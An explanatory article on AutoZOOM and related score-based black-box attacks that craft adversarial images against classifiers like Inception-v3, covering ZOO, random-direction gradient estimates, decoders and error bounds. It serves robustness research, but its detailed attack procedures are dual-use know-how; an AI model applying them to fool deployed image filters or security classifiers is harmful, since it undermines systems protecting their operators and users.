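# AutoZOOM and Black-Box Attacks on Image Classifiers by Uniformly Sampled Directions

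## Attacking an image classifier through its answers alone

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person still recognizes what it shows. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to make such images when the attacker can only submit images to the classifier and read its answers. It belongs to a family of attacks that nudge the image in random directions, record how the classifier's scores change, and use those changes to choose the next move. Researchers measure these attacks by how many queries they use. Each image submitted to the target classifier is one query, and a query budget is the most queries the attacker may use to attack one image.

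A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. Inception-v3, a network that much of this literature attacks, takes colour photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue brightness for each pixel. The length of the list, called the image dimension d, is therefore 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203. Attackers usually scale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It gives each image 1,000 scores that add up to one, and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception-v3 mislabel images by altering only the last bit of each pixel value, a change too small for the eye to detect.

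### What the attacker sees and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while in a black-box attack the attacker has only its answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides black-box attacks by what an answer contains. A score-based attack, such as AutoZOOM, uses the scores for the classes, and a decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. Decision-based attacks are much harder because the label stays the same until the image crosses into another class. Scores shift a little with almost any change to the image, so every query gives the attacker some information about which changes help.

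An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen by the attacker. Some target labels are harder to reach than others. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's best-performing attack loss required an average distortion of 1.94 when the target was the easiest wrong digit for each image and 6.03 when it was the hardest.

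### Two ways of stating the problem

Those distortions are L2 distances, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the coordinates. The other common measure, L-infinity, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The two can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. Raising every coordinate of an Inception-v3 input by one brightness level out of 255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.004 but an L2 distance of about 2.0. Changing a single coordinate from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. Neither measure matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is better.

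Their own attack treats distortion as something to minimize. Write x for the original image and δ for the change. The attacker then looks for the δ that solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every coordinate of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Here f is an attack loss that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. For a targeted attack, it can be the strongest rival class's score minus the target class's score. The weight c sets how much distortion the attacker will accept for progress on f. In the MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but the higher values distorted the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for a good c for each image, trying 20 values and running 10,000 optimization steps for each.

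Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fixed the permitted distortion in advance instead. The attacker chooses a radius ε and looks for the δ that solves

maximize L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ no larger than ε,

where y is the true label and L is the classifier's ordinary training loss, which is high when the true label gets a low score. The standard method is projected gradient descent. The attacker takes a step that raises the loss, pulls the image back into the ball of radius ε if the step has left it, and repeats.

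Because of this difference, comparing query counts between the two formulations is not very informative unless the distortions also match. Inside a ball, all misclassified images are equally good, so the attacker stops at the first one and reports how many queries it took and how often the budget ran out. An attacker who minimizes distortion has no such natural stopping point. The first misclassified image may lie well outside the ball that a rival had to stay within, so counting only the queries up to that image can understate how many the attack needs. Counting until the distortion settles includes queries that the rival never had to make.

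### What a gradient is worth

Under either formulation the attacker wants to know which way to move, and the gradient gives the answer. It is a list of d slopes, one for each coordinate, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate rises. For a small change δ,

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x) · δ,

so if no coordinate may move by more than ε, the best move shifts each one by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. The loss then changes by ε times the sum of all the slopes' sizes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took this as the reason adversarial examples exist at all: the limit on each coordinate stays the same as images get larger, while the sum grows with the number of coordinates, so a great many tiny changes add up to one large change in the output. A white-box attacker obtains all d slopes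 at once by backpropagation, the calculation that also trains the network. One signed step of this kind is the fast gradient sign method, and projected gradient descent is its repeated form.

Random noise is far less effective than a perturbation in a chosen direction. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) added random noise to 100 ImageNet photographs in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, and none of five networks assigned the target label to any of them.

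The direction need not be exact, however. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) took a single signed step on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using the gradient's true sign for a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates and a random sign for the rest. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images. Since a random sign is right half the time, about 60% of the signs were correct overall, which is rough but well above chance in so many dimensions. A black-box attacker can therefore use a poor estimate of the gradient, and has two ways to get one.

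### Borrowing the gradient from another model

The first approach uses a surrogate model, a classifier that the attacker owns. The attacker makes an adversarial example for the surrogate with full white-box access, then submits it to the target, hoping it works there too. Researchers call this a transfer attack. With a ready-made surrogate, the attack needs no queries before the final submission. Some attackers instead train the surrogate on the target's answers, which requires some queries.

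Untargeted attacks transfer well from one network to another. Liu and colleagues made examples on one ImageNet network and tried them on a second, which labelled only 5% to 39% of them correctly, depending on the pair. For targeted examples, the second network gave the chosen label to between 0% and 4%. Making each targeted example against four networks at once raised this to between 11% and 46% on a fifth network that the attack had not used, though with larger distortions. The same experiments partly explain why targeted examples transfer less well. Different networks place the edge of the correct class in similar places, so a change that moves an image out of that class on one network tends to do so on another, but their gradients at the same image are almost perpendicular.

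Targeted transfer has since improved, but unevenly. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, most of them with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Nine of the attacks transform the image during the calculation, and their average targeted success rates across thirteen models, including the surrogate, ranged from 8.7% to 56.6%. The best of the nine reached 93.6% on one target network, 41.5% on another, and 0.2% on a network trained with adversarial examples. An attacker with a particular target and label in mind cannot know beforehand which of these cases applies, and a pure transfer attack gives them no way to learn from a failed attempt. Some later attacks combine transfer with querying, using a surrogate's gradient to help choose the queries.

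### Measuring the gradient: ZOO

The second way is to measure the slopes on the target itself. Suppose the attacker raises one coordinate by a tiny amount β, the probe length, and the loss comes out at 3.0002. Lowering the same coordinate by β gives 2.9998. With β = 0.0001 the two images lie 0.0002 apart and the losses 0.0004 apart, so the slope is about 2. In general

slope along coordinate i ≈ [f(x + βeᵢ) − f(x − βeᵢ)] / 2β,

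where eᵢ is the list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. This is a symmetric finite difference. It costs two queries, and its error shrinks with the square of β until rounding in the scores begins to swamp the difference between them. The same calculation works along any direction, not only along a coordinate. Optimization that uses only such function values, and never a true gradient, is zeroth-order optimization.

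Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. They kept Carlini and Wagner's formulation but had to replace the attack loss, which depended on internal values of the network that a black-box attacker cannot read. Their version uses the logarithms of the published scores:

f(x, t) = max{ (largest log score among classes other than t) − (log score of t), 0 },

where t is the target class. The logarithm matters because a well-trained network often gives nearly all of its score to one class. In one of their tests Inception-v3 gave "bagel" 97.0% and the target class, "grand piano", 0.0006%. Doubling the piano's score would change the plain difference between the two by six millionths. On the logarithmic scale the gap starts at about 12 and shrinks by 0.69, a difference the attacker can measure.

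The difficulty is that an Inception-v3 input has 268,203 coordinates. A symmetric difference uses two queries per coordinate, so one complete gradient estimate takes 536,406 queries. A one-sided difference compares every probe with the same unchanged image, which reduces the total to 268,204, as Ilyas and colleagues noted. At ten milliseconds per query, the symmetric estimate takes about an hour and a half. A targeted attack may need hundreds of steps, each requiring a new estimate.

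At each iteration, ZOO estimates the slopes of only 128 randomly chosen coordinates, using 256 queries, and changes only those coordinates. Adam, a standard optimizer, sets the size of each change using running averages of that coordinate's past slopes and of their squares. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses the curvature along each coordinate as well, and found that Adam was usually faster and produced smaller distortions.

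For large images, the attack adds three techniques to save queries. The first is dimension reduction. The attacker searches for a small perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers and enlarges it to the full 299 × 299 × 3 by bilinear interpolation, a standard way to resize images. The number of free coordinates is called the attack dimension, d', and measuring every slope once now takes 6,144 queries. However, the smaller space may contain no adversarial example. The second technique, the hierarchical attack, therefore starts with the coarse grid and moves to finer ones, 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128, when progress slows. The third, importance sampling, determines which coordinates to measure on the finer grids. It favours regions where the perturbation has already grown large, on the assumption that these regions matter most to the classifier's output.

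With the coarse grid alone, Chen and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet photographs. They allowed 1,500 iterations for each, or at most 384,000 queries, fewer than one complete symmetric estimate requires. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the photographs, with an average L2 distortion of 1.20, compared with 0.37 for the white-box attack. They fixed the weight c at 10 for every image because searching for a good value on each would have taken too much computation.

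The evidence for the other two techniques, importance sampling and the hierarchical scheme, comes from a single difficult image, the bagel, for which the coarse grid had not yielded even an untargeted adversarial example. With all its techniques enabled, ZOO first got the classifier to label the image a grand piano at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. Without importance sampling, this took until iteration 17,403, and without the hierarchical scheme, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations, the limit for the run.

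ZOO's targeted attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time on MNIST and 96.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, compared with 26.7% and 5.3% for Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred from a surrogate. The surrogates had the same architecture as the targets, which should have helped the attack transfer, but they were rather weak because their training started from only 150 images.

ZOO also assumes that the attacker can submit pixel values with finer gradations than a standard image file can store. Its probe length of 0.0001 is about one fortieth of a brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the image in such a file would round the change away. ZOO's larger drawback is the number of queries it needs, because each pair of queries gives the slope along only one coordinate. Tu and colleagues replaced this step with probes that move every coordinate of the search space at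 once.

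## How AutoZOOM works

AutoZOOM keeps ZOO's objective, its optimizer (Adam) and its reduced search space. Tu and colleagues changed how the attack estimates gradients, how many queries it uses for each estimate, and how it enlarges the perturbation to the size of the image.

### The objective

Write x₀ for the original image, so that x can stand for the image the search has reached. The attacker adjusts a short list δ′ of d′ numbers, and a function D, called the decoder, turns this list into a full-size perturbation, so that x = x₀ + D(δ′). The attacker then tries to

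minimize ‖x − x₀‖₂² + λ · loss(x, t),

where loss(x, t) is ZOO's loss on the log scores for the target class t, and λ does the job of Carlini and Wagner's weight c. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the log score of the original label minus the highest log score of any other class, or zero if that difference is negative. From here on, f means the whole expression.

In ZOO's attack on the bagel, with "grand piano" as the target, the gap between the two log scores started at about 12. With λ = 10, the value Tu and colleagues used to start every ImageNet attack, f starts at about 120, and a perturbation with an L2 length of 2 would add only 4 to it. Early in the attack, lowering f therefore means raising the piano's score almost regardless of distortion. Once "grand piano" has the highest score, the second term is zero and f can be lowered only by reducing the distortion.

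### One iteration

AutoZOOM measures the slope along a random direction u, a list of d′ numbers with length 1, drawn so that every direction in the small space is equally likely. (One way to draw it is to fill the list with independent, normally distributed random numbers and divide by the length.) The gradient estimate is

g = b · [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β · u,

where β is again the probe length and b is a scaling factor. The fraction is the slope along u, a single number, and multiplying it by u turns it back into a direction. Because the search takes place in the small space, "x + βu" is shorthand for the image x₀ + D(δ′ + βu). With q random directions, the attack averages the q estimates.

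For an ImageNet photograph with q = 1, an iteration goes as follows:

1. The attacker decodes the current δ′, adds the result to the photograph, submits the image and computes f from the scores that come back.
2. The attacker draws a random u with 3,072 coordinates, decodes δ′ + βu, submits that image too and computes f again.
3. The difference between the two values, divided by β and multiplied by b and u, gives g.
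4. Adam uses g to update all 3,072 numbers in δ′.

An iteration takes q + 1 queries, since all q probes share the same f(x). With one probe, that is two queries, compared with ZOO's 256. The attacker can calculate the distortion part of f exactly without a query, but Tu and colleagues estimate the slope of f as a whole.

ZOO used symmetric differences, which would take 2q queries for q directions. At q = 1, symmetric and one-sided differences both take two queries, and symmetric differences are more accurate. For this reason, *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same kind of estimator to training neural networks, switches to symmetric differences at q = 1. AutoZOOM uses one-sided differences throughout. One benefit is that every iteration submits the current image, so the attacker learns immediately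 whether it already succeeds.

The one-sided slope is slightly wrong because f curves between the two points. *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) shows that the error is at most Lβ/2 if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. Tu and colleagues keep this error small by setting β = 1/d, which is about 0.0000037 for Inception-v3. A probe of that length, spread over 3,072 coordinates, changes each number in the small grid by roughly 7 × 10⁻⁸, less than a fifty-thousandth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. AutoZOOM therefore depends even more than ZOO on a target that accepts unrounded pixel values.

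The scaling factor b is less intuitive. Averaged over all possible directions, the slope times u equals the gradient divided by the number of coordinates, so setting b to that number would make the estimate correct on average. Any single estimate would then be much too long, however: in 3,072 dimensions, typically about 55 times the length of the gradient itself. Tu and colleagues set b = q instead, because this choice comes close to minimizing an upper bound they derive for the mean squared error. It also simplifies the formula. Multiplying by q cancels the division by q in the average, and the estimate becomes a plain sum,

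g = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + s_q u_q,

where s₁ is the measured slope along u₁, and so on.

### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the search space has only three coordinates and the true gradient is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The attacker does not know this gradient and draws the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The slope along that direction is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8, so the estimate is 1.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.08, 0, 1.44). Its cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.36, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The estimate is poor because it misses the second coordinate, where the gradient is largest, and gives the third coordinate a slope of 1.44 when the true slope is 0.

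A second draw gives (0, −1, 0). The slope along it is −4, and −4 × (0, −1, 0) = (0, 4, 0), which has a cosine of 0.8 with the gradient. The direction pointed away from the gradient, but multiplying by the negative slope reversed it. The same happens with every direction that points away from the gradient, so apart from the small error due to β, an estimate from one direction is at worst perpendicular to the gradient, and therefore useless, but never points away from it.

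Averaging the two estimates gives (0.54, 2, 0.72), and b = 2 doubles this to (1.08, 4, 1.44). Both vectors have a cosine of about 0.88, higher than that of either single estimate. The attacker has used three queries, one for the current point and one for each probe. A third direction perpendicular to the first two, (0.8, 0, −0.6), has a slope of 2.4. It adds (1.92, 0, −1.44), bringing the sum to exactly (3, 4, 0).

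The sum works this well because the directions in the example are perpendicular. Cheng and colleagues prove that, of all the estimates available from q measured slopes, the gradient's projection onto the space spanned by the q directions has the highest squared cosine with the gradient. When the directions are perpendicular, this projection is the plain sum. If two directions overlap, the sum counts the shared part twice, so Cheng and colleagues make their random directions perpendicular before using them. AutoZOOM omits that step, but this makes little difference because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. However, a handful of directions covers very little of a space that large, and a complete gradient would take 3,073 queries.

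### From estimate to step

The attack passes g to Adam, with an initial step size of 0.002, to update δ′. From each coordinate of δ′, Adam subtracts the step size times the running average of that coordinate's past estimates, divided by the square root of the running average of their squares. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, point out that multiplying all the gradients by a constant doesn't change the step, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

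As a result, Adam takes almost the same steps whether the attacker uses b = 1, b = q or b = d′. The steps differ slightly only because Adam adds a constant of 10⁻⁸ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The error analysis behind b = q would matter more for an optimizer that did not rescale the gradient estimate, but even then the attacker could offset a different b by changing the step size. The weight λ does not cancel, because it multiplies only one of the two terms in f and so changes the gradient's direction as well as its length.

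On the first iteration, Adam also discards the sizes of the estimates, because the ratio of the averages is +1 or −1 for every coordinate with a nonzero estimate. After the first draw in the example, Adam would lower the first and third coordinates by 0.002 each, although their estimates were different sizes, and leave the second alone. Later steps also use earlier estimates. With Kingma and Ba's default settings, each new estimate gets a weight of 10% and the weights of older ones shrink by a tenth per iteration, so a step depends mainly on the last ten or so directions. An attack that measures one direction at a time can therefore benefit from several measurements at each step, provided the gradient changes little over those iterations.

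### Two stages and a moving weight

Tu and colleagues divide the attack into two stages. In the first, exploration, q is 1 and each iteration takes only two queries. The attacker takes many inaccurate steps until the target classifier first gives the wanted label, which they call the initial success. In the second stage, exploitation, the attacker can raise q to get better estimates and reduce the distortion. With q = 4, for example, an iteration takes five queries. The attack ends when the query budget runs out and returns the least distorted adversarial example it has found.

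Before the initial success, any step that lowers f is useful, and finding one takes at least two queries. Afterwards, the image is close to the edge of the target class, and the attacker needs a more accurate direction to move it back towards the original without crossing that edge. Raising q is optional, however. In their targeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues got distortions similar to ZOO's with q = 1 throughout. In their untargeted attacks, they used q = 5 in the second stage on those two datasets and q = 4 on ImageNet.

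AutoZOOM also adjusts the weight λ every S iterations, multiplying it by 10 if the attack has not yet succeeded and halving it if it has. S is 100 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. λ starts at 0.1, 1 or 10 on the two small datasets and always at 10 on ImageNet. Because λ changes during the attack, AutoZOOM needs only one run, whereas Carlini and Wagner's search for a weight would require a black-box attacker to make a full run's queries for each candidate. Tu and colleagues used the same rule for ZOO in their comparisons.

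For example, an ImageNet attack might first succeed at iteration 2,500, after 5,000 queries. By then λ has risen from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000. The attack now sets λ back to its starting value of 10 and clears Adam's running averages. From then on λ only falls, and ten halvings take it to about 0.01. As λ falls, the distortion term gradually comes to dominate. It pulls the image back towards the original until the image leaves the target class. The second term of f then becomes positive again and pushes the image back towards the target class, with less force after each halving. Eventually the push may be too weak to return the image to that class, but this does no harm because the attack has kept its best successful image.

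Tu and colleagues justify the two resets empirically, reporting that the resets reduced the distortion for every attack method in the comparison. The way Adam works suggests why clearing the averages would help. Just before the initial success, the slopes include that of a loss multiplied by 1,000, and their squares are very large. Under Adam's default settings, the average of the squares fades by only 0.1% per iteration, so without a reset it would keep the steps small long after the success, when only the much smaller slopes of the distortion remain. The reset also keeps estimates scaled by b = 1 in the first stage from mixing with estimates scaled by a larger b in the second.

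### The decoder

AutoZOOM has two kinds of decoder. The version called AutoZOOM-BiLIN uses the simpler one, ZOO's bilinear resizing, which works on each colour channel separately and fills in each new pixel with a weighted average of the nearest values in the small grid. The other version, AutoZOOM-AE, uses part of an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The first half, the encoder, compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, and the second half turns the grid back into an image. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. The attacker then discards the encoder and uses the second half as D. The training needs images but no labels or queries to the target.

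Both versions search the same small grids:

| Dataset | Image size (d) | Search grid (d′) | d′ as a share of d | Images used to train the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 × 1 (784) | 14 × 14 × 1 (196) | 25% | 50,000 digits from MNIST8M, a separate collection |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 × 3 (3,072) | 8 × 8 × 3 (192) | 6.25% | 9,900 images from the test set |
| ImageNet | 299 × 299 × 3 (268,203) | 32 × 32 × 3 (3,072) | 1.15% | about 9,000 images from ten classes |

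The autoencoders are small. On ImageNet, the decoder passes the 32 × 32 grid through convolutional layers of 16 filters, each covering a 3 × 3 patch. It enlarges the grid between layers by repeating pixels, then makes the final enlargement, from 128 × 128 to 299 × 299, by bilinear resizing, as the simple decoder does.

Tu and colleagues train a decoder because of an observation they take from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, that a successful perturbation often contains a faint pattern resembling the shape of the target class. A network trained to generate digits or dogs from a few numbers might produce such patterns more readily than a resizing routine would. The argument is plausible but indirect, because the autoencoder learns to reconstruct complete pictures, while the attack uses it to produce small differences between pictures, which were not in its training data.

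The choice of training images also matters. On CIFAR-10, Tu and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the test images they did not plan to attack, so its training data included thousands of images from the same source as the attacked ones. On ImageNet, they picked ten of the 1,000 classes at random, took both the images to attack and the target labels from those ten, and trained the autoencoder on other images from the same classes. The decoder was therefore specialized in the classes used in the experiment. A real attacker who knows the original and target labels could collect such images, but would have to collect new ones and retrain for other classes. Bilinear resizing needs no training, and Tu and colleagues recommend it as the practical choice for testing a model's robustness.

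### Uniform in the small space, smooth in the image

AutoZOOM draws its directions uniformly in the small space, but they are no longer uniform once the decoder maps them to the image. Suppose an image has three pixels and the attacker searches over two numbers, a and b, which the decoder turns into the perturbation (a, a, b). The first two pixels are neighbours and always change together, so no probe can raise the first while lowering the second.

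If the true gradient is (3, 4, 0), the slope for a is 3 + 4 = 7 and the slope for b is 0. Two directions are enough to measure both slopes, and the decoded result, (7, 7, 0), has a cosine of 0.99 with the gradient. If the true gradient is (3, −4, 0), the restriction hurts. The first two pixels' slopes nearly cancel, so the slope for a is 3 − 4 = −1, and the decoded result, (−1, −1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.14 with the gradient. The restriction therefore helps only when neighbouring pixels have similar slopes.

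Bilinear resizing does the same on a larger scale. Each cell of the 32 × 32 grid corresponds to a patch of about 9 × 9 pixels, so resizing cannot produce patterns finer than the grid. It also amplifies smooth patterns more than rough ones. In one colour channel of the grid, a uniform shift in brightness with length 1 grows to a length of about 9.3 when enlarged to 299 × 299. A checkerboard of the same initial length, in which neighbouring cells have opposite signs, grows to only about 3.1, because interpolation between opposite values passes through zero. A direction drawn uniformly in the small space is therefore far from uniform in the image. It has no component along most of the 268,203 dimensions and is strongest along the smoothest patterns.

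This amounts to a prior, a guess the attacker makes about the gradient before sending any queries. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) lists AutoZOOM's autoencoder among the methods that bring prior knowledge into a query-based attack, and Cheng and colleagues group AutoZOOM with attacks that confine random search to a subspace chosen using prior knowledge. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) explicitly bases an attack on the preference for smooth patterns. Comparing AutoZOOM with an attack that biases its sampling therefore means comparing two priors, which cannot show how much an attack gains from having a prior at all.

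The decoder's small space improves the first gradient estimates only if it contains more of the gradient than a random space of the same size would. If the attacker chose the space at random, a uniform direction within it would be equally likely to point anywhere in the full space, so on average it would match the gradient no better than a direction drawn from the full space. Tu and colleagues explain the decoder's benefit mainly by the smaller number of dimensions, since zeroth-order methods need more iterations as the number of coordinates grows, but this cannot be the whole explanation.

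An experiment by Yan and colleagues fits this argument. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images within randomly chosen subspaces, allowing 2,000 queries per image. Once the subspace had more than about 500 of the 3,072 dimensions, adding dimensions barely changed the failure rate or the number of queries. At 2,000 dimensions the attack failed on about 10% of the images, much as it did in the full space. They took this as a sign that the problem really has fewer dimensions than the image does, but concluded that random subspaces offer only a limited improvement. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested smoothness directly in white-box and transfer attacks, and found that restricting perturbations helped only when their smooth components were kept.

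Because of this restriction, the attack can follow only part of the gradient. Lang and colleagues show that, for a decoder that only combines a few perpendicular patterns of length 1, the gradient in the small space, mapped back to the full one, is the projection of the true gradient onto those patterns. More queries cannot recover the rest. They argue that the missing part is negligible in fine-tuning large models, because the gradients there lie mostly in a small subspace. For images, its size depends on the photograph and the classifier. The least distorted adversarial example may well lie outside the decoder's range, as Cheng and colleagues note of such attacks in general. ZOO's hierarchical scheme could widen the search space during an attack, whereas AutoZOOM keeps the same decoder throughout.

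## What the mathematics says about uniform directions

The decoder determines which perturbations AutoZOOM can produce, and how well the attack searches among them depends on the gradient estimate. If the loss is locally linear, meaning that the slope measured with a short probe equals the true slope, a simple formula gives the estimate's accuracy. AutoZOOM's probes are short enough to make local linearity a reasonable approximation, provided the target returns its scores with enough digits.

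Optimization researchers call AutoZOOM's slope-weighted average of random directions a random gradient-free (RGF) estimator. In the formulas below, d is the number of dimensions the attacker searches, which is d′ for an attack on a reduced grid.

### How close the estimate comes to the gradient

Write G for the true gradient. With the scaling factor b, the estimate is

g = (b/q) · [(G · u₁)u₁ + (G · u₂)u₂ + … + (G · u_q)u_q].

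The average error of the estimate g follows from two other averages. One is the average of G · g, which measures how far g extends along the gradient G. The squared coordinates of a unit vector u add up to 1, and they all have the same average when u is sampled uniformly, so each averages 1/d. This holds for any choice of axes, including one with an axis along G, so (G · u)² averages ‖G‖²/d and G · g averages b‖G‖²/d.

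The other is the average squared length of g. Multiplying out the square of the sum gives q² products. In q of them a direction meets itself, and the average is ‖G‖²/d. In the remaining q(q − 1), two independent directions meet, and the average is only ‖G‖²/d². Adding these up gives

average of ‖g‖² = b²‖G‖²(d + q − 1) / (qd²).

Since ‖g − G‖² = ‖g‖² − 2G · g + ‖G‖², the average squared error, as a fraction of ‖G‖², is

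1 − 2b/d + b²(d + q − 1) / (qd²).

This is smallest at b = qd/(d + q − 1), where it equals 1 − q/(d + q − 1).

The cosine similarity follows from the error. However an attacker rescales an estimate, its relative squared error cannot fall below one minus its squared cosine with G. The squared cosine must therefore average at least q/(d + q − 1). It also averages at most q/d, which is the figure for the projection of G onto the space spanned by the q directions, the best estimate that space contains. When q is much smaller than d, the two limits almost coincide, and the typical cosine is about

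√( q / (d + q − 1) ).

| Directions (q) | Queries (q + 1) | Typical cosine, d = 268,203 | Typical cosine, d′ = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| 50 | 51 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.061 | 0.50 |

The cosine grows only with the square root of the number of directions, so doubling the cosine takes about four times as many directions. Reaching a squared cosine of one half takes d − 1 directions, or about 268,000 queries in the full image space. By that point, random directions overlap so much that half as many perpendicular directions would give the same squared cosine.

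These cosines are low even for a crude attack. When Ilyas and colleagues set a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and guessed the rest, the cosine between their sign pattern and the true one was about 0.2. An RGF estimate needs about 11,000 directions to reach 0.2 in 268,203 dimensions, and 128 directions in 3,072 dimensions. The comparison is rough, because one cosine is computed from signs and the other from slopes, but it shows why such attacks take many small steps instead of one large one.

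Adam's running average of past estimates improves on these figures. At the default setting, it is equivalent to averaging 19 equally weighted directions, so with q = 1 on the 3,072-number grid, the averaged estimate would have a cosine of about 0.08 with the true gradient if that gradient stayed constant. In practice the gradient changes slowly. In an attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Ilyas and colleagues found that the gradients at successive steps typically had a cosine of about 0.9.

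The right-hand column of the table gives the cosine with the gradient on the small grid, not with the gradient of the full image. If the 3,072-dimensional space were chosen at random, the part of the image gradient inside it would typically have a cosine of 0.107 with the whole gradient. The combined cosine for 50 directions would then be 0.127 × 0.107, or about 0.014, which is no better than sampling in the full space.

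### What AutoZOOM's error bound can establish

Tu and colleagues justify their choice of b with a more general result, their Theorem 1, which does not require the loss to be linear. It covers any differentiable loss whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L, and it bounds the average squared error by

4 · [ b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d² ] · ‖G‖² + [(2q + 1)/q] · b²β²L².

The last term accounts for the error from curvature along the probe. With b = q = 1 and β = 1/d, it is only 3L²/d². Strictly speaking, a network built from rectified linear units, as most image classifiers of the time were, has no finite L, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. These jumps should matter little if few units switch within the length of a probe.

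The scaling factor b enters mainly through the square bracket, which is smallest at b = dq/(2q + d). When q is much smaller than d, this value is close to q, so AutoZOOM uses b = q. The exact formula for a linear loss supports that choice. With 50 directions on the 3,072-number grid, the optimal b under that formula is 49.2, and using 50 instead gives the same error to four decimal places.

The theorem cannot show that the estimate is better than guessing that the gradient is zero, however many directions are used. The following argument is not in Tu and colleagues' paper. At the best b, the bracket equals (d + q)/(d + 2q), which starts near 1 and falls towards one half as q grows, but never reaches it. The whole bound therefore never drops below 2‖G‖². Guessing zero takes no queries and has an error of exactly ‖G‖².

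For 50 directions in 3,072 dimensions, leaving out the curvature term, the figures as multiples of ‖G‖² are:

| Scaling factor b | Exact error for a linear loss | Bound from Theorem 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 4.00 |
| 49.2 (exact optimum) | 0.984 | 3.94 |
| 50 (b = q) | 0.984 | 3.94 |
| 3,072 (correct on average) | 61.4 | 250 |

The gap comes from the proof rather than the estimator. Tu and colleagues split the error into a random part and a systematic part, then double both to cover a cross term that averages zero. They also replace the random part with the squared length of the estimate, which is larger, and separating out the curvature error adds further factors of two. These simplifications are common and barely change the best value of b. But the estimate beats a guess of zero by only a small margin, and the looser bound no longer shows that it does.

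Squared error is also a poor predictor of how well an attack will work. The estimate with an error of 0.984 still has a cosine of 0.13 with the gradient, which is useful. Every row of the table has that same cosine, since b changes only the length of the estimate. The theorem is therefore weak support for raising q in AutoZOOM's second stage. The cosine formula is better support, because going from one direction to four doubles the cosine while increasing the queries per iteration from two to five.

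### Whether the distribution of directions matters

AutoZOOM draws its directions uniformly from a sphere, but other choices are common. An attacker could draw each coordinate independently from a Gaussian without rescaling the vector, set every coordinate to plus or minus the same value at random, or pick a single coordinate. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, asked which distribution gives the smallest average squared error when the probe is very short. They required only that the estimate point along the gradient on average, whatever the gradient is, which means that the average of vvᵀ over the random vectors v must be a multiple of the identity matrix.

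Their theorem gives a minimum and two conditions, either of which is enough to reach it. The simpler condition is that v always has the same length. If the vectors are scaled so that their squared length averages 1, the squared length of a one-direction estimate is (G · v)²‖v‖². When ‖v‖ is always 1, this averages ‖G‖²/d however the vectors are distributed, and the relative error is 1 − 1/d, the same value as the earlier formula gives for b = q = 1. Uniform directions, random signs and random coordinates all have fixed length, so all three reach the minimum.

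Gaussian vectors do not reach the minimum, because their length varies and the longer ones count for more. The average squared length of the estimate is then ‖G‖²(d + 2)/d², which exceeds the minimum by a relative 2/d. That is less than 0.1% on AutoZOOM's ImageNet grid and less than 0.001% in the full image space, so the choice between Gaussian and uniform directions hardly matters for images. It would matter for a distribution that occasionally produced very long vectors, since the error grows with the average fourth power of the length.

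The result for single coordinates is more surprising, because ZOO measures slopes along single coordinates. On average, each of these slopes is as informative as a slope along one of AutoZOOM's dense directions, although the amount of information varies more when a few pixels dominate the gradient. If AutoZOOM needs far fewer queries than ZOO in the same search space, something other than the average error of the estimate must explain the difference.

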